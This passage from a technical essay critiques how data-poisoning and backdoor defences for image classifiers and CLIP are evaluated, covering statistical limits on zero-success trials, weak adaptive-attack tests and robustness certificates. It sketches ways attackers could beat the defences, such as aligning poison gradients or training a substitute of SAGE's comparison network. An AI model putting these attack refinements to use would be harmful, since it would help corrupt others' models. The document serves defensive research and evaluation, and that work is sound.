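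$$p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 13.9\%,$$

so 13.9% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. An attack that works on one target in eight is compatible with a table full of zeros. The limit falls slowly as trials are added:

| Independent trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

No attack succeeded against poison adversarial training at a radius of 8 across 100 datasets, which is much stronger statistical evidence than the original study's zero successes in 20 trials. But the original attack used a defended surrogate and twice the radius, so the larger test was easier for the defense to pass.

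In their 2021 results, Geiping and colleagues report ±5.59% beside success rates of zero from 20 trials. That figure equals $0.25/\sqrt{20}$, probably because they used the maximum variance of a yes-or-no outcome, 0.25, and forgot to take its square root. The correct worst-case standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{20}$, or 11.2%. But even that applies only to a success rate of 50%, and the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero when nothing succeeds. The exact limit avoids both problems.

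A single success leaves even more room. One in 20 is a rate of 5%, with an upper limit of 21.6%.

### More targets or more victims

Instead of 20 targets with one victim each, an evaluator can use ten targets with eight victims each, as Geiping and colleagues did when they compared attack objectives. This gives 80 outcomes instead of 20, but victims that share a target aren't independent. With $T$ targets, $V$ victims per target and a correlation of $\rho$ between victims with the same target, the results are worth about

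$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{TV}{1+(V-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. For ten targets and eight victims, that is 80 if $\rho=0$ and only 10 if $\rho=1$. The design beats 20 single trials only when $\rho$ is below about 0.43.

The published standard errors give a rough measure of the correlation between victims that share a target. Bullseye Polytope fooled three of the 80 ResNets (3.75%), with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, which fits only if all three victims shared one target. Gradient matching on the six-layer network had 86.25% success and a standard error of 9.4 points, so the 80 victims gave about as much information as 13 independent trials. For the same attack on the ResNet, they gave about as much as 59. Because the correlation varies this much, an evaluator can't assume it is small.

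With no successes, the data provide no estimate of $\rho$. Zero successes in 80 victims puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3.7% if the victims are independent, but at 25.9% if victims with the same target always agree. Only testing new targets reliably narrows that range, and this adds little compute when the trials share a surrogate.

Training several victims for the same target shows how much the outcome depends on random weights and batch order. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports an attack success rate of 1.0% ± 0.0% for one version of EPIC. Its figures suggest three repetitions on the same 100 datasets, each with one success. The ±0.0% means only that the repetitions agreed. One success in 100 targets is still compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%.

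### How defence papers handle the adaptive test

Papers that propose defences often include a short section on adaptive attacks, but very few of the attackers they describe have trained a surrogate under the full defence.

The EPIC paper assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but it doesn't run an adaptive attack or retrain a surrogate. It argues that the attacker would need poisons whose gradients cluster throughout training. According to the paper, optimising for this would take a prohibitive amount of computation and might weaken the attack, and starting from similar images wouldn't produce such clusters. The paper leaves a better choice of starting images to future work.

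The geometry of the gradients gives a reason to test this argument. If each poison's gradient has a cosine of $c$ with the target's, and the components orthogonal to the target's gradient are unrelated across poisons, the cosine between any two poisons' gradients is $c^2$. At $c=0.26$ this is only 0.07, so the poisons look isolated. But an attacker could align these components by adding a term to the matching loss that rewards similarity between poisons. The attacker could also train a surrogate with EPIC to see which poisons survive.

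Later tests of EPIC in *SAGE* also leave it unclear how EPIC works. Against gradient matching at a radius of 8, EPIC discarded 39% of the training images but only 12% of the poisons, a smaller share than random deletion would have removed. Attack success still fell from 75% to 10%. EPIC's designers report that only about 8% of poisons matter when the victim trains from scratch, so the drop would make sense if EPIC found those few. Losing so much clean data could also have lowered attack success by changing how the model trained, and an attacker would need to know which explanation is right.

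*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents OTCCLIP, a defence for CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. OTCCLIP breaks up poisoned pairs by giving each image the best-fitting caption from a large pool, and measures fit by comparing parts of the image with individual words. In the adaptive test, the attacker optimises a trigger patch for 100 steps so that poisoned images fit their malicious captions. The attack had a 0% success rate on two datasets.

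Zhang, Gao and colleagues don't say how they trained the attacker's encoders, so it is unclear whether those encoders had the defence. They also don't report how many poisoned images kept their malicious captions, or how often the optimised trigger succeeded on an undefended model. The trigger may have been ineffective even without the defence. In their main results, one standard trigger succeeded only 6.9% of the time on undefended models trained on one of the two datasets. In their tests of targeted poisoning, nearly all the rates are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests 16 targets. If so, a result of zero successes is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 17.1% (one-sided 95% limit).

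Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, add a small extra branch to the network before training. Backdoors are usually easy to learn, so the branch tends to pick them up. Additional losses push the branch and the main network to learn different things, and the defender deletes the branch afterwards. The researchers tried three adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, each at a radius of 8:

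| What the attacker wants the poisons to do | Success before the defence | Success against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's predictions uncertain, so that it learns the backdoor slowly | 99.99% | 0% |
| Stop the extra branch from learning the backdoor | 99.84% in the main branch | 0.01% |
| Keep the features of poisoned images close to those of clean ones | 80.84% | 1.90% |

The attacker's objectives include terms aimed at the defence, but no surrogate was trained with the losses that separate the two branches. The results from before the defence was applied also seem to come from the surrogates. In the attack on prediction uncertainty, the model's accuracy at that stage was 88.23%. This fits a surrogate trained for ten epochs better than the researchers' undefended ResNet-18s, which reached about 94%. There is no result for a fresh, undefended network trained on the finished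 poisons.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to the optimised triggers transferring poorly between training runs. If they are right, the triggers might fail on any new network, with or without the defence. Their explanation fits well with one observation, that poisons designed to keep the backdoor out of the extra branch did so on the surrogate but not in the defended victim, where the branch absorbed them.

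Results with different branch sizes also suggest that a better attack exists. WaNet, an existing attack that warps images slightly, succeeded 1.33% of the time against the standard branch of two blocks, but more than 80% of the time when the branch had one block or three. The defence seems to depend on a close fit between the branch and the trigger, and the attacker chooses the trigger after learning the size of the branch. The researchers suggest adjusting the branch for new attacks, but a defender wouldn't know which attack to adjust it for.

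*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repairs a CLIP model that already contains a backdoor, so it isn't a training-time defence. The attacker in its test also controls the model's training as well as its data. The test is still useful here because the attack runs part of the defence. Every five training steps, the attacker copies the model, applies two repair updates to the copy, and uses the copy's gradient to make the backdoor harder to remove. The full repair takes roughly 3,100 updates, so the attacker simulates only the beginning of it. In another version, the attacker weakens the signal that guides the repair.

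| Attack | BadCLIP (small patch), after repair | BadVision (whole-image perturbation), after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.82% | 0.63% |
| Simulates two repair updates | 0.01% | 0.76% |
| Weakens the repair signal | 0.09% | 0.06% |

All four adapted backdoors worked before the repair, with success rates of 97% or more, so this study passes the check that is missing from the previous two. But three of the four adapted attacks did worse against the defence than the attacks they extend. The attacker could have switched off the extra term and kept the original result, so the adaptation wasn't helping. A full repair takes 42.5 minutes on one graphics card, so an attacker could simulate it a dozen times in under nine hours.

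Wang and colleagues also tested the defence's assumption that its repair data are clean. Adding one poisoned image to the 20,000 clean ones raised BadCLIP's success rate from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. An attacker with any influence over the repair data therefore doesn't need to find a weakness in the repair algorithm.

*SAGE* cleans data before training, so an attacker has no defended training run to imitate. It uses a network trained separately on CIFAR-100 to compare each image with a few that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. The paper describes how an informed attacker could make poisons look less like the verified poisons or more like the clean images, and argues that its setting makes this difficult, but its reported success rates come from standard attacks. CIFAR-100 is public and training the comparison network takes about half an hour, so an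 attacker could train a substitute and add the substitute's similarity score to the matching loss.

### Certificates give a limit from the other side

Even a careful attack can only set an upper limit on a defence's robustness, because a better attack may always exist. A certificate instead proves that no permitted change to the training data could alter a particular prediction.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gets such proofs by enclosing all the weights that training could reach. For each weight, the method tracks a lower and an upper bound. At every step it finds bounds $g^L$ and $g^U$ on the gradient, over all permitted poisons and all weights still inside the enclosure. With step size $\alpha$, the new bounds are

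$$\theta^L_{k+1}=\theta^L_k-\alpha\,g^U_k,\qquad \theta^U_{k+1}=\theta^U_k-\alpha\,g^L_k.$$

If every set of weights in the final enclosure gives the target its correct label, the attacker can't win.

The two-weight model shows both the value of this and its main difficulty. Take the target $(1,2)$ with correct label −1, the clean example $(0,1)$ with label −1, and the poison $(2,-1)$ with label +1, which the attacker may move by 0.5 in each coordinate. The victim starts at $(0,0)$ and takes steps of size 1 on the average gradient. The attack succeeds if the target's output rises above zero:

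| Training steps | Output after training on the poison (2.5, −0.5) | Highest output the bounds allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.71 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −0.97 | +0.12 |

For three steps, the bounds prove that the target is safe from every permitted poison, which no number of failed attacks could do. At the fourth step they no longer prove this, although the attack is getting weaker. The bounds get looser with each step because they assume that the attacker can pick a new poison and the worst weights in the enclosure every time. A real victim trains for thousands of steps and has millions of weights. With evasion adversarial training, the bounds would also have to cover the defender's perturbations at every step.

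This calculation applies to one set of starting weights, one order of the data and one attack radius. Failing to get a certificate doesn't mean the model is vulnerable.

Another kind of certificate comes from splitting the training set into separate parts, training one model on each, and taking a vote among the models. An altered image can then change only one vote. With 500 poisons, the correct label needs a lead of more than 1,000 votes, because each poison can move one vote from the correct label to the adversarial label. For CIFAR-10, this means over 1,000 models trained on fewer than 50 images each, and such models would be very inaccurate.

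Some theoretical guarantees in this field do not certify a model against poisoning. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* proves that training with the EPIC defence reduces the loss in much the same way as training on all the data. This supports the claim that EPIC preserves the model's performance, but it puts no limit on how often an attack can succeed.
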